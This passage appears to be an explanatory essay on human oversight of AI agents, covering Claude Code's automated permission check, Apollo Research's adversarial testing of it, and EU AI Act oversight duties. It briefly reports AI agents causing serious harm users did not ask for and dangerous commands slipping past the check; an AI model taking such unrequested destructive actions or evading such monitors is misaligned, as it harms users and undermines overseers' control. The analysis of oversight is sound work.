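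Evidence from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

### When to remove the human check

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The evidence favours a change like this when another check catches more than the human reviewer does, and the reviewer either adds little or spoils more than they fix. An employer who knows only that its reviewers are bad has a reason to improve the checking, though not necessarily by removing them.

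One objection is that somebody must be accountable for what the tool does. A person who approves nearly everything can be named as responsible but exercises little judgement. It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever decided to use the tool and set its limits, since they could have chosen differently. Still, people harmed by a decision may want a human who can hear their side and reverse it. An appeal afterwards can give them that, but approving each action in advance doesn't.

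Rare failures are a more serious objection, because a single automated check may make the same mistake in thousands of sessions, whereas different people miss different dangerous commands. Fixes can also create new gaps. Anthropic strengthened the check after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with deliberately harmful examples. In a new test, the check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

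People who no longer review ordinary actions may also be unprepared for unusual ones. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to take over at a bad moment, much like the control-room operators Bainbridge described.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the test, the testers would have stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through. Review still makes sense, because saving one production database from deletion could be worth more than all the time spent reviewing. That time would probably be better spent on a few dangerous actions than on hundreds of routine ones.

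### What EU law asks of operators

The European Union's AI Act regulates both providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Articles 4, 14 and 26 contain its main rules about the competence of the people involved.

Article 4 originally required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who deal with AI (quoted in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, 2024). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July 2026. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but the article explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones in particular.

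The old wording seemed to offer more protection, but it isn't clear how much has been lost. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). A company could have met a duty like that with a short course, and the trials give little reason to think that a short course helps people catch more errors.

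Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI Literacy Deployer Obligations 2026* argues that a company can't do this without first ensuring basic AI literacy across the organisation. That is doubtful, since a company could train its few overseers well and everyone else badly. After the 2026 change, the law no longer requires a particular level of AI literacy from staff in general, but it will require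 competence from anyone who oversees a high-risk system.

The 2026 regulation delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules without rewriting Articles 14 and 26. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Annex III systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for some products if existing safety law protects people at least as well.

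These duties wouldn't apply to many of the operators in the recorded failures. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as the man who asked ChatGPT about salt, from deployer obligations, and it doesn't cover military systems. Its rules on competence apply mainly to people at work, who already have employers to train them.

### Can people do the oversight the law requires?

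Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules of this kind assume abilities people don't have. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and found that the evidence didn't support this assumption. People often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations don't reliably help them. Worse, nominal oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame from the agency that chose it to the employee who uses it.

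Much of this criticism also applies to Article 14. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard when people who know about it still miss errors. Romeo and Conti, citing legal scholars, also say the Act doesn't deal with the problem adequately.

Oversight can work, which weakens Green's argument if he means that it never does. Very experienced radiologists often overcame wrong advice, and people working with a weaker AI tended to improve on it. Whether oversight works depends on the people, the tool and the task, so a law can't ensure it just by requiring someone to be present.

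Green proposed that agencies should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable and that evidence supports their planned oversight. A small employer may not be able to afford a trial with a thousand people, but it could plant 50 realistic errors in a week's work and count how many its reviewers catch. Article 14 does not set a minimum number they must catch.
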